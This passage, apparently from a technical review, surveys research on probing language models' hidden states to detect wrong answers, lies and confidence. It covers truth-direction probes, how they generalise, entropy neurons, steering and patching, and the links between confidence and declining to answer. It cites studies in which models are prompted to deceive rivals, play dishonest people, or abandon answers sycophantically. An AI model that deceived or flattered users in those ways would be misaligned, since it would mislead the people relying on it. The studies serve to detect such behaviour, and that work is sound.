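In another experiment, Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B differently worded instructions to deceive rivals and compared two probes on each version. One was trained on ally trials with that wording, and the other on ally trials with a reference wording. For one version, both probes were 100% accurate on held-out ally trials, but their AUROCs on rival trials were 0.080 and 0.986, so held-out accuracy did not predict one probe's failure.

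The game is much simpler than a real question. The prompt states the bit, so the successful probes may have read a retained copy of it. They also had about twice as many training examples as the ally-only probes, and these included labelled lies, which a developer may not have. Jayabahu applied such probes to a version of the game in which the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. Their AUROCs fell as low as 0.282, although new probes trained on that version reached 1.000. Training on both kinds of user removed one ambiguity but did not produce a general detector of truth.

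Aliasing is rarely perfect in real datasets, but partial aliasing can be almost as misleading. If 95 of every 100 questions are either about a famous person and answered correctly or about an obscure person and answered incorrectly, a probe that detects only fame will have about 95% accuracy on a random held-out sample. Its accuracy will fall to 50% on questions where fame and correctness agree only half the time.

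### From single facts to counting and arithmetic

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) looked for a truth direction, a direction in hidden-state space that separates true statements from false ones. They trained probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on held-out statements of the same form. But in layers 4 to 10, their AUROCs were near 0 on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia."

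Probes trained on simple statements about cities and countries may fail on negated ones because they detect only whether the city and country belong together, and a match makes a simple statement true but a negated one false. By the middle layers, however, probes trained on the same simple statements also worked on negated ones, so a failure at one layer doesn't rule out a more general signal at another.

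Changing the task caused failures that moving to a later layer didn't fix. At layer 25, the results included:

| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Counting matches in a list of two cities | Counting matches in a list of five cities | 0.57 |
| Counting matches in a list of five cities | The same task | 0.82 |
| Sums with one operation | Simple, negated and combined facts | 0.96 |
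| Sums with two operations | Sums with three operations | Below 0.65 |

A five-city statement might be "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." The second row shows that a linear probe can partly separate true statements of this kind from false ones, so a usable signal was present even though the first probe failed. Training on the two-city task may have prepared the first probe poorly because a model can solve that task by checking two facts, without counting. The five-city statements are also longer, and Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty.

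The successful transfer between sums and geography in the third row is striking because the two subjects have little in common on the surface. It weakens the argument that every probe learns only the vocabulary of its training set. But the same kind of transfer failed between two sets of sums that differed by a single operation, so similarity of subject is a poor guide to whether a probe will work.

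How widely a probe works depends on the wording around the statements as well as on the statements themselves. When Poulis and colleagues added "Is the following correct?" before the statement, the probe directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to those found without the question. Probes trained without the question did much worse at some layers when tested with it. But adding the question also improved some transfer between tasks, raising the average in the third row to 1.00.

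### Kinds of truth and kinds of lying

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of statements on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Five datasets covered definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Two others covered lying. In the sycophancy set, a model lied by abandoning its earlier answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the expectation-inverted set, the model was prompted to play a dishonest person, so a true statement broke the user's expectation and counted as a lie.

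Probes had AUROCs above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on. Probes trained on any one of the five kinds of truth also worked well on the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on the two kinds of lying. The lowest AUROC was about 0.28, for a probe trained on the expectation-inverted set and tested on the five kinds of truth.

The definition of lying explains part of that last failure. True statements counted as lies in the training set, so a probe that detected plain truth would have learned it with the sign reversed. But if the reversal were the whole explanation, probes trained on plain truth should have scored far below 0.5 on the expectation-inverted set, and they scored about 0.55. The instruction to act dishonestly may also have changed the hidden states.

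Ying and colleagues could train a single probe that did well on all the datasets by giving it examples from every one. They also explain why directions that look unrelated can still work on each other's data, which matters for the nearly perpendicular directions in the correlational studies. The usual measure of overlap treats every part of the hidden state equally, even parts that hardly vary. They weighted it by the covariance matrix of the test data, Σ:

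overlap = (w_A·Σw_B) / √((w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B))

For example, probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary overlap of −0.8. Suppose the two numbers in the hidden state vary independently, with variances of 100 and 1. The weighted overlap is then (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or 0.83. The probes rank most answers similarly because the second number varies much less than the first.

The weighted overlap explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary measure. This is not very surprising, because the weighted overlap is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, and a probe whose scores closely match those of a successful probe will also succeed. Calculating the overlap requires a probe already trained on the new kind of data, so developers can use it to explain a failure, but not to predict one when they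 have no labels for that data.

Post-training can also make probes generalize less well. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, probes trained on other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 before post-training and 0.62 after. Tests on a base model are therefore weak evidence of how well probes will work on the assistant made from it.

### New styles, specialties and exams

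Most comparisons between datasets change several things at once, so they can't show which change caused a probe to fail. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, tried to change one thing at a time. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and paired each with a right and a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rewrote each question-answer pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, a clinician's shorthand and casual internet language.

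They trained probes on textbook prose in four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, asking each model whether the answer was medically correct. The average losses in AUROC were:

| Change | Average loss |
|---|---|
| New writing style | 0.10 |
| New medical specialties | 0.03 |
| New exam questions, from MMLU-medical | 0.12 |
| New exam questions, from MedMCQA | 0.21 |

The specialty result suggests that a medical probe could cover fields missing from its training data. The style result is also encouraging, and it held up when a different language model did the rewriting and when the researchers used questions written by patients. The loss on the two exams is more worrying because both have the same four-option format as MedQA. Style didn't account for the loss either, as the researchers found when they rewrote MedMCQA questions to resemble MedQA ones. The probe may have learned something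 about how MedQA's writers construct wrong answers, although a difference in difficulty between the exams could also contribute.

The losses aren't perfectly comparable. For each writing style, the researchers reported the layer that scored best on that style's test questions, but for the new exams they kept the layer that had worked best on MedQA. This may exaggerate the gap between the style and exam losses, though they report that many layers gave similar results, which makes a large exaggeration less likely.

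The probe beat entropy and agreement between samples by 0.06 to 0.11 in AUROC, but only matched P(True), the probability the model gives to "yes" when asked whether an answer is correct. In this experiment the probe read the hidden state while the model was answering that same question, so a developer with access to token probabilities could get the same performance without training a probe.

### Unanswerable questions and misleading passages

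Some inputs change what the model should do, not just the subject or style. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) sorts wrong answers into four types according to whether the model repeats them across samples and whether it gives their tokens high probability. Output-based methods have the most difficulty with "entrenched" errors, where the model confidently repeats the same wrong answer.

Chauhan included 500 unanswerable questions from the SelfAware dataset. Models often gave confident, repeatable, made-up answers, and the best output-based method for Llama-3-8B had an AUROC of only 0.59. For GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best AUROC was 0.53. A linear probe on Llama's last layer fell to chance, while one on an intermediate layer remained weakly predictive.

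Every question in this set was unanswerable, so recognising such questions wouldn't help a probe distinguish a good response from an invented answer. The result is compatible with earlier work in which probes separated unanswerable questions from answerable ones. It does mean that a developer can't assume a probe for wrong answers will also detect invented answers to unanswerable questions.

Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, used questions that came with supporting passages and had a language model rewrite the passages to include plausible falsehoods. They sampled 15 answers per question with no passage, with the correct passage and with the false one. False passages often led models to give wrong answers to questions they had mostly answered correctly without a passage.

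On these questions, a measure of epistemic uncertainty based on the logits tended to fall for three models, though it stayed fairly stable for a fourth, gpt-oss-20B. The measure treats large logits as evidence:

uncertainty = K / Σ(aₖ + 1)

Here the aₖ are the K largest logits. If K is 2 and the logits are 20 and 18, the uncertainty is 2/40, or 0.05. Logits of 30 and 28 give 2/60, or 0.033, but the same output probabilities, because softmax depends only on differences between logits. A fall in this measure therefore does not prove that the output probabilities became more concentrated, but it does show that the measure failed as a warning signal when one was most needed.

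The prompt also told the models to answer only from the supplied passages, so a model that repeated a false passage was following its instructions. Being true and being faithful to the passage then required different answers, much like the secret bit and the called-for answer in Jayabahu's game. When passages are accurate, the two usually agree, and a probe trained on those cases could learn either. Zhou and colleagues found that probes beat most output-based measures on trivia, mathematics and common misconceptions, but they tested the probes without misleading passages. We therefore can't tell from those scores whether hidden states would have revealed the errors that the false passages caused.

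### Full hidden states and compact summaries

The choice of what to give the probe also affects how well it transfers. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, compared 19 kinds of input under the same conditions, using models' own answers to questions from seven datasets. The datasets had three formats: short answers, yes-or-no questions and multiple choice. Selected AUROCs were:

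| Input to the probe | Same dataset | New dataset, same format | New format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states averaged over tokens and layers | 0.828 | 0.797 | 0.640 |
| Last token's hidden state at the last layer | 0.819 | 0.792 | 0.603 |
| Attention to the question versus the answer so far | 0.824 | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Internal Variance | 0.756 | 0.760 | 0.746 |

The first column averages five models and the others cover only Qwen-3-8B, so subtracting one column from another doesn't give an exact drop in performance. The ranking still clearly reversed, with full hidden states hard to beat on familiar data but much worse than Internal Variance on new formats.

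Internal Variance consists of three numbers. Two describe how much the hidden states differ between layers, and the third is the entropy of the output. A probe with three weights can fit far fewer of a dataset's peculiarities than a probe with thousands. More flexible probes, such as small neural networks, also generally transferred worse than linear ones. But the success of Internal Variance is not purely evidence about hidden states, since output entropy is a measure of output confidence.

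When the input is a single number, a linear probe mainly learns whether a high value indicates a right or a wrong answer, and that relationship can reverse between datasets. Srey and colleagues found pairs of training sets whose probes ranked the same test answers in roughly opposite orders. The best kind of input also changed substantially on Gemma-3-12B, so the table doesn't show that any one kind is best for every model.

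They then tested probes trained on all seven datasets on individual claims from long answers about people, books, films and other subjects. The probes using compact inputs still had some ability to detect errors without labels from these new tasks. On Qwen they were among the best methods on average, but on Gemma and Llama, methods that needed no training often did as well or better. On some subjects, the probes did about as well as guessing. A developer who has no labels yet could find such a probe a useful starting point, but would need to check it before relying on it.

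### One truth direction or many local signals

These results have two possible explanations. A model may have a general truth direction that a probe trained on narrow data mixes with local features, such as the presence of "not". Or the model may have many separate signals, each useful for a limited range of questions and none general enough to be called a truth direction.

Transfer between very different kinds of data favours the view that the signals are general. If they were entirely specific to one kind of data, it would be hard to explain why a probe trained on sums works on geography, or why one trained on definitions works on fiction. Poulis and colleagues also cite work in which transfer improved when researchers trained on more than 40 datasets, as we would expect if variety helps a probe ignore features specific to one dataset.

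The probe that succeeded on all of Ying and colleagues' datasets is weaker evidence of a general signal because it was trained on examples from every one. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. For geography questions, the first is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the second is always 0. For medical questions, the two numbers swap roles. A probe with weights (1, 1) classifies both subjects perfectly by adding a separate signal for each, but it has learned nothing that would help with law. Testing on a kind of question left out of training could distinguish this probe from one that had found a general signal.

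The failures on longer lists, new exams and new answer formats favour the local reading. So does another experiment by Ying and colleagues, who removed four directions that worked across all their datasets and could still train accurate probes for individual datasets. These probes did little better than guessing on the other datasets. A language model wrote most of the statements, so some of these local signals may come from its habits of wording rather than from representations of truth.

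Ying and colleagues conclude that general and local directions coexist, which fits the evidence better than assuming that only one kind exists. The evidence for a general signal is weaker when the task is to detect a model's own mistakes. The most impressive transfer involved statements that researchers supplied. Srey and colleagues tested probes on answers the models had produced, and probes on the full hidden states transferred poorly to new formats.

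### Truth and what a model takes to be true

Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024) that early truth probes failed on negated statements. They argue that the obstacles are conceptual as well as empirical, because even if a model has something like beliefs, a probe that classifies true and false statements well isn't necessarily measuring those beliefs.

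A probe trained on facts the model has learned correctly can't distinguish what is true from what the model believes, because the two agree on those facts. They differ on the question about how much of the brain people use, so a probe for the model's belief should give the false answer "10%" a high score, and a probe for truth should give it a low one.

If new questions resemble the tested ones, a developer can reasonably rely on a probe that predicts errors, whatever it measures. What it measures matters when the developer wants to use it elsewhere, because the usual reason to expect it to keep working is that it measures something general about the model. Jayabahu cites an encouraging result on models trained to give wrong answers in certain contexts. Probes on the middle layers usually indicated the correct answer even when the model's output was wrong. This is evidence that probes can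 separate a model's knowledge from its output in some cases, though the experiment required knowing in advance when the model would answer wrongly.

### A minimum set of tests

A claim that a probe generalises should therefore rest on at least five tests:

| Test | Example | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Make the possible targets disagree | Right answers about obscure engravers and wrong ones about famous people | A probe that detects fame instead of correctness |
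| Change one thing at a time | The same questions in another style, then another subject in the original style | Which change causes a failure |
| Leave a whole dataset and task out of training | Train on trivia and test on arithmetic | A sum of local signals that looks general |
| Include inputs that call for a different response | Unanswerable questions and misleading passages | A probe that works only when the model has a suitable question and reliable information |
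| Compare simpler methods on the same new data | Entropy and P(True), fitted to the same training labels | A probe that adds nothing to output confidence |

Famous people are important in the first test because they account for most associated hallucinations, which probes detect poorly. Common misconceptions belong there too if the claim is that the probe measures uncertainty.

The researcher should fix the probe's weights, layer and cut-off before looking at the new results. If the probe fails, a second probe trained on the new data can help explain why. If the second probe succeeds, as with the lists of five cities, the information was available but the first probe didn't extract it.

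Evaluations should report results for each condition separately because an average can hide that a probe's scores are reversed in one of them. A probe with an AUROC of 1 on ordinary statements and 0 on negated ones averages 0.5, the same as a probe that has learned nothing. Reversing all its scores would raise the AUROC on negated statements to 1 but lower it to 0 on ordinary ones.

The tests also have to be large enough to detect the losses that matter. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.80 has a 95% interval of about ±0.06. Comparing two separate sets of that size could reveal a loss of 0.21, as on MedMCQA, but not one of 0.03, as on new specialties. Detecting the smaller loss reliably would take more than 800 right and 800 wrong answers in each set.

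## Experiments that change hidden states and measure confidence

A probe can predict a model's errors from information that the model never uses. To find out what the model does use, researchers change a hidden state partway through the computation and measure the effect on the model's confidence. These experiments give good evidence that some internal signals control how confident a model appears. The same signals don't necessarily track the truth, and in several of the experiments they do so only weakly.

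### Steering, patching and ablation

Suppose a model answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France and then reports 90% confidence. Suppose also that two of its hidden states each contain a number that rises and falls with its confidence, s₁ at the last token of the answer and s₂ at the token after it. Both numbers are 0.9 for this answer. For an answer about an obscure engraver, both are 0.3 and the model reports 30% confidence.

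Steering adds a direction to a hidden state, usually the difference between the mean hidden states for high-confidence and low-confidence answers. If adding 0.4 to s₂ raises the model's reported confidence in its answer about the engraver, changes in that direction can affect reported confidence. But steering can push a hidden state further than any real question would, so s₂ might still have no effect on reported confidence in ordinary use.

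Patching copies a hidden state from one run into another. Researchers might scramble the word "Paris" so that both numbers fall to 0, then restore only s₂ from the original run. If the report returns to 90%, s₂ is sufficient to produce it. Ablation removes a component by setting it to 0 or to its average over many inputs. If the report changes when s₂ is removed, s₂ was necessary for the original report.

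A component can pass one test and fail the other, depending on how later layers combine the two numbers:

| Later layers use | Report after restoring only s₂ | Report after removing only s₂ |
|---|---|---|
| The larger number | 90% | 90% |
| The smaller number | 0% | 0% |
| The average | 45% | 45% |

If later layers use the larger number, s₂ is sufficient but not necessary, because s₁ serves as a backup. If they use the smaller one, s₂ is necessary but not sufficient. If they use the average, both tests show a partial effect.

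### Neurons that adjust output confidence

Stolfo and colleagues used ablation to study entropy neurons. These neurons are in the final layer's MLP and appear to lower confidence by increasing the hidden state's norm in directions that have almost no direct effect on the logits.

Suppose the part of the hidden state that determines the logits has length 1 and gives "Paris" a logit of 2 and "Lyon" a logit of 0, so "Paris" has a probability of 0.88. An entropy neuron adds a vector of length 1.73 at right angles to this part. The combined length becomes √(1² + 1.73²), or 2, and normalisation halves the whole vector, including the original part. The logits become 1 and 0, and the probability of "Paris" falls to 0.73. "Paris" is still the top answer because halving the logits doesn't change their order.

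Researchers first noticed entropy neurons because they have large output weights but little direct effect on the logits. Training penalises large weights, so the ones that remain probably do something useful. To test whether these neurons act through the normalisation, Stolfo and colleagues ablated six of them in GPT-2 Small, first letting the normalisation respond to the change and then holding its scaling factor at the original value. Fixing the factor substantially reduced the entropy neurons' effect, in some cases to a small fraction, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons.

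The penalty used in pretraining explains why a model might learn to do this. With logits of 2 and 0, the penalty is 0.13 if "Paris" is right and 2.13 if "Lyon" is. Halving the logits changes these to 0.31 and 1.31. The neuron therefore raises the penalty by 0.19 when the top answer is right and lowers it by 0.81 when it is wrong, which reduces the average penalty if the top answer is wrong more than about 19% of the time. Similarly, the strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small slightly raised the penalty on correct predictions and prevented large penalties on confident mistakes, such as when the model predicted that "Mes" would continue as "Mesotherapy" and it didn't.

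Stolfo and colleagues also gave GPT-2 Small 100 tokens followed by the same 100 tokens again. Models become very confident in repeated text because they can copy it. When the researchers kept the strongest entropy neuron from rising above its average activation in the first copy, the entropy of the model's predictions in the second copy fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been lowering the model's confidence. The neuron's activation fell when the researchers disabled attention heads that detect repetition, so at least in this case it was responding to a pattern in the text. The experiment is not evidence that the neuron responds to missing knowledge in general.

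Token frequency neurons adjust confidence by moving the output probabilities towards or away from each token's overall frequency in the language. These frequencies are a sensible fallback when a model has little other information. One such neuron in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model lowers confidence by making common tokens less likely and rare ones more likely. The model tends to predict common tokens more often than they occur, so suppressing them brings its predictions closer to the true frequencies.

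Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in several model families, but the largest model they tested was LLaMA 2 7B, so it is uncertain how much current large models rely on these neurons. They may not matter much for error detection, because both kinds of neuron affect the output probabilities, which a developer can measure without looking at hidden states.

### Recognising names

An earlier signal, more closely tied to what the model can recall, appears when the model processes a name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labeled an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got every fact wrong.

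They then used sparse autoencoders to look for features that were active on the last token of known names but not of unknown ones, or the reverse. They scored each feature by subtracting the share of names in one group that activated it from the share in the other. A feature active on 80% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.75. To avoid features that worked only for, say, films, they chose those with the highest minimum score across the four subjects. The best feature for unknown names responded to altered names such as "Michael Joordan" and to the non-existent film "20 Angry Men".

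The researchers tested whether these features affect behaviour by asking the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model 100 questions about unknown names. Without steering, the model declined some of them. When they steered it with the unknown-name feature, it declined almost all of them, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. Steering with the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one case it led the model to invent an answer about a made-up player called Wilson Brown.

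The steering was very strong, with an added vector about twice as long as the hidden state. If the two were at right angles, their sum would be √5, or 2.24, times the original length, and normalisation would shrink the original contents to 45% of their usual size. No ordinary question produces a hidden state like that, so the model might have declined to answer partly because the change disrupted its processing.

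A form of ablation gives stronger evidence. The researchers altered every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none could write in the unknown-name direction. Refusals fell sharply, although this change adds nothing to the hidden state. The direction therefore seems sufficient and largely necessary for refusal in this small model. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

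The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on the base model, which had not yet been trained to decline questions. This suggests that post-training used a signal that pretraining had already produced. The unknown-name features also reduced later layers' attention to the name, and models usually retrieve facts about a name through this attention.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues describe a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model refuses by default because features for "can't answer" are active unless features for familiar names suppress them. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. In their account, recognising his name suppressed the refusal even though the model couldn't recall a suitable paper.

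Here is how such an error could arise, using invented numbers. Suppose a model declines whenever a score is above 0. The score starts at 2, and recognising a name subtracts 3. An unfamiliar engraver's name leaves the score at 2, so the model declines. A famous person's name lowers it to −1, so the model answers, whether or not it has stored the fact the question asks for. If it hasn't, it produces a plausible answer.

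This fits the finding by Cheang and colleagues that most errors based on learned associations are about well-known people. It also limits the use of name recognition as a warning, because a detector based on it could flag the engraver question but would tend to miss an obscure question about a celebrity.

### Where stated confidence is stored

When a model is asked how sure it is of an answer it has given, it could assess the answer only then, or it could use an assessment it has already stored. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested these possibilities in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly in Gemma 3 27B with questions from TriviaQA.

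The prompt contained a question, the model's earlier answer, a line break, and then instructions to rate the answer on a scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". It ended with a colon, after which the model gave its rating. When the model processes the line break, it can use the whole answer but not the rating instructions, which come later. So if changing the hidden state at the line break changes the rating in a way that is specific to confidence, the model must have assessed its answer before receiving those instructions.

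The researchers found this in several ways:

| Change | Effect on stated confidence |
|---|---|
| Steering at the line break | Rose or fell with the direction added, most strongly in layers 21–25 |
| Steering at the final colon | Also rose or fell, but most strongly in layers 30–35 |
| Scrambling the answer, then restoring the line break's state | Recovered 24% of the confidence lost |
| Replacing the line break's state with an average | Partly disrupted the rating |
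| The same changes one token after the line break | Little or no effect |

The order of the layers suggests that the signal starts at the line break and reaches the colon later. Changes to the last token before the answer, whose hidden state produces the answer's first word, did not affect the rating. So the model does not seem to get its stated confidence directly from that hidden state.

In the most convincing test, Kumaran and colleagues took the line break's hidden state from a question with a low confidence rating and put it into a run on a question with a high rating. The rating fell, although the question and answer in the text stayed the same. Swapping in a state from another highly rated question had a much smaller effect, so the fall was not just the result of inserting a state from a different run. The swap shows that something associated with low confidence transfers between questions.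 However, questions with low ratings may also tend to be on more obscure subjects, so we can't tell from this test whether the transferred state represents a probably wrong answer or just an obscure subject.

The steering was much gentler than in the experiments on names. At the stronger of the two main settings, the added vector was 15% as long as the hidden state. Kumaran and colleagues used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, to check whether steered hidden states resembled natural ones. For 90% of natural pairs, the similarity at the line break was between 0.998 and 1.000. The stronger setting gave 0.992 to 0.994, which they describe as within the natural range, but it is below it. Steering still worked at a fifth of that strength, where the hidden state should remain within the range, so the main conclusion doesn't depend on unnatural states.

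More importantly, the effects are partial. If scrambling an answer lowers the model's rating from 0.85 to 0.05, recovering 24% of the loss raises it only to 0.24. A full recovery was unlikely because restoring one hidden state leaves all the others scrambled, but we would also expect a partial recovery if the line break were one of several routes from the answer to the rating.

Blocking attention between particular tokens shows more clearly how much each route contributes. When Kumaran and colleagues stopped every later token from attending to the answer, the model's rating changed in 70% of cases. When they let only the line break attend to it, the rating changed in 40%. So the line break can preserve much of the information, but not most of it. They regard stored confidence as the dominant mechanism without ruling out others, though these figures support a large role more clearly than a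 dominant one.

They also asked whether the stored signal just repeats the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Six summaries of those probabilities, including the average and the lowest, together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence. Adding the line break's hidden state to the same regression explained a further 38%:

unique share = R²(hidden state and probabilities) − R²(probabilities) = 0.48 − 0.10 = 0.38

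R² is the fraction of variance explained. The extra 38% is strong evidence that the hidden state contains something about the rating beyond these six numbers. It is weaker evidence that the model evaluates its answer separately, because the six numbers cover only the tokens the model chose and omit how it spread probability over the alternatives. The regression was also linear, so it would miss a nonlinear relationship between the probabilities and the rating.

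The main results also held in Qwen 2.5 7B. Magistral Small, a reasoning model, differed only in that ablation at the line break had no effect on its ratings, although patching and swapping there still did. Probes found confidence information throughout its written reasoning, especially near the end, so the model probably had other copies to use. The table at the start of this section shows the same pattern for a model that uses the larger of two numbers.

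### Detecting and correcting errors

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the stored signal also helps a model recognise its mistakes. Gemma 3 27B answered 75.5% of about 7,200 trivia questions correctly. The researchers then showed the model each of its answers, asked whether the answer was correct, and let it answer again. Accuracy rose to 79.2%.

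The model accepted 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. The answers it rejected were usually wrong. The errors it accepts could easily include a misconception such as the claim that people use only 10% of their brains.

Kumaran and colleagues used d′ to measure how well the model separated right answers from wrong ones. It is 0 when the model accepts both equally often and rises as the difference grows. On the 1,000 questions in the patching experiment, d′ was 1.17. Scrambling the answers lowered it to 0.09, and restoring the hidden state at the line break in layer 30 raised it to 0.89. The patch thus restored 74% of the lost d′, calculated as (0.89 − 0.09)/(1.17 − 0.09).

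Ablating the same hidden state had almost no effect on d′, apparently because the state at the last token of the answer serves as a backup. At layer 27, ablating that token's state lowered d′ to 0.82, and ablating both states lowered it to 0.31.

In the same experiment, probes could read information that the model doesn't appear to use. Probes on some tokens after the line break could also predict whether the model would accept its answer. But restoring the hidden states at those tokens, at any layer, didn't restore the model's ability to detect errors.

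Kumaran and colleagues argue that error detection requires an evaluation separate from the process that generates the answer. They say that a model that always writes its most probable answer has no basis for rejecting it if confidence comes only from that probability. This is too strong as a general argument, because a model whose most probable answer has a probability of 0.3 could reasonably conclude that the answer is probably wrong.

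Their measurements support the claim better than the argument does. Among wrong answers, the average log-probability of the answer's tokens didn't predict which answers the model would reject (AUROC 0.48), while stated confidence did (0.74). The model was using something other than the probability of the words it had written, though this could have been the probabilities of alternatives.

They also tested whether the hidden state shows which errors the model can fix. Among 856 wrong answers that the model changed, a probe at the line break predicted which new answers would be right with an AUROC of 0.61, while the model's stated confidence and output probabilities together did no better than guessing. This suggests that the hidden state contains some information about whether the model can produce a better answer, but 0.61 is too low to be of much practical use by itself. The probe's AUROC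 was above 0.8 when the researchers replaced the model's answer with a wrong one of their own.

### Features for uncertainty and for error

In the experiments on stated confidence, a single signal could reflect both how unsure a model was and how likely it was to be wrong. In *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, using multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test.

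They called an answer confident if its entropy was in the lowest quarter and uncertain if it was in the highest. Comparing uncertain right answers with confident right answers gave them sparse autoencoder features associated with uncertainty. Comparing confident wrong answers with confident right answers gave them features associated with error. Some features appeared in both comparisons. The researchers then suppressed features by setting their strengths to zero while leaving the rest of the hidden state as it was. The results for Llama were:

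| Feature associated with | Number found | Effect of suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty only | 700 | One feature alone lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points |
| Error only | 255 | For 68% of those tested, almost no change in accuracy |
| Both | 102 | Suppressing a selected 55 together raised accuracy by 1.1 points |

In Gemma, the most harmful uncertainty feature lowered accuracy by 8.7 points. Only 42% of Gemma's error features had no effect on accuracy, but the average effect across all the error features was also close to zero.

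Patel and colleagues conclude that uncertainty features are essential to the model and error features are inert, but the first claim fits the uncertainty features with the largest effects better than it fits the whole group. Of the 160 uncertainty features they tested in Llama, 63 could be suppressed individually without lowering accuracy, and suppressing all 63 together barely changed it. The features whose suppression lowered accuracy most were in the last layers, just before the model chooses an option. A feature there could be active when the model is unsure and also carry part of the answer, so suppressing it would lower accuracy for a reason unrelated to uncertainty.

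The comparison between the two groups of features may also be unfair. The average activation of the strongest uncertainty features differed by more than six standard deviations between confident and uncertain answers. For error features, the difference between right and wrong answers was always less than 0.8 standard deviations. Removing a stronger signal would normally have a larger effect, whatever the signal represents. A fairer test would change the hidden state by the same amount for both groups.

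Some of the inert features may look associated with error only by chance, because the researchers tested thousands of features at the 5% significance level without correcting for the number of tests. When they used a looser definition of confidence, only 7.5% of Llama's error features stayed in the same category, though most of the others moved to the group associated with both uncertainty and error. Classifiers trained on the error features also did little better than guessing. The safest conclusion is that this method didn't find a strong, separate signal of error. Such a signal could still exist in a form that sparse autoencoders miss. For example, Wang's probes on full hidden states detected some of the wrong answers on which a model's samples all agreed.

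Suppressing a selection of the features associated with both uncertainty and error lowered Llama's error rate only from 38% to 37%, but it reduced the average entropy of the model's answers from 0.82 to 0.21. A developer who relies on output confidence to catch errors could easily be worse off, because the model was wrong almost as often while appearing far more certain. Suppressing features chosen only for their ability to reduce entropy lowered accuracy by almost 11 points.

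Developers can also read these features, without suppressing them, to predict whether an answer is right. Three features from one layer did this for Llama's answers with an AUROC of 0.79. The entropy of the output had an AUROC of 0.81, so the main advantage of the features is that they are available before the last layers have run.

### Deciding whether to answer

Confidence is most useful to a model if it affects what the model does. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave models difficult multiple-choice questions, first with four answers and then with a fifth option to decline.

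Without the option to decline, GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right. With it, the model declined 56.6% of them, and its accuracy on the rest rose to 69.1%. Its output confidence from the first round was the best predictor of which questions it would decline. The difficulty of a question, measured by how often GPT-4o got it right over 20 runs, added little to the prediction once the researchers had taken confidence into account. At a confidence of about 77%, the model was equally likely to answer or decline.

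Kumaran and colleagues then steered Gemma 3 27B, whose hidden states they could change. Steering it towards low confidence made it decline 66.5% of questions, and steering it towards high confidence lowered this to 7.0%. The steering clearly affected the decision, but it may not have done so by changing confidence. They had found the steering direction by comparing questions on which the model strongly preferred an answer over declining with questions on which its preference was weaker. That comparison could also produce a direction that simply makes the model more or less likely to choose the fifth option, declining.

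In a further analysis, the researchers attributed 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence from declining to answering, and 26% to a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision. The 67% figure is inconclusive because it is partly circular. Gemma always chose its most probable option, so it declined exactly when the fifth option, declining, was more probable than any of the other four. The researchers' measure of confidence included that same probability. The GPT-4o results avoid this problem because the researchers measured the model's confidence before offering the option to decline, but these results are correlational.

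The models' stated confidence also helped predict when they would decline to answer, even after the researchers controlled for output confidence. But it was worse than output confidence at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. So a signal can influence a model's decisions more than the signal's accuracy justifies.

The steering results show how large the gap between confidence and correctness can be. The published percentages work out as follows for every 100 questions:

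| Steering | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards low confidence | 20 | 14 | 66 |
| Towards high confidence | 50 | 43 | 7 |

Steering towards high confidence more than doubled the number of right answers but tripled the number of wrong ones. Steering towards low confidence made the model decline about two-thirds of the questions, but its accuracy on the rest was only 59.2%, compared with 53.7% when it answered nearly everything. Accuracy would have stayed at about 54% if the model had declined questions at random, and would have risen to 100% if it had declined every question it would have got wrong.

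## Studies comparing stated confidence with hidden states

If a model's hidden states contain information about its mistakes, the simplest way to get it would be to ask the model how sure it is. The patching experiments showed that the confidence a model states comes partly from an evaluation stored just after its answer. But probes often predict errors better than stated confidence does, so asking seems to miss some of the information.

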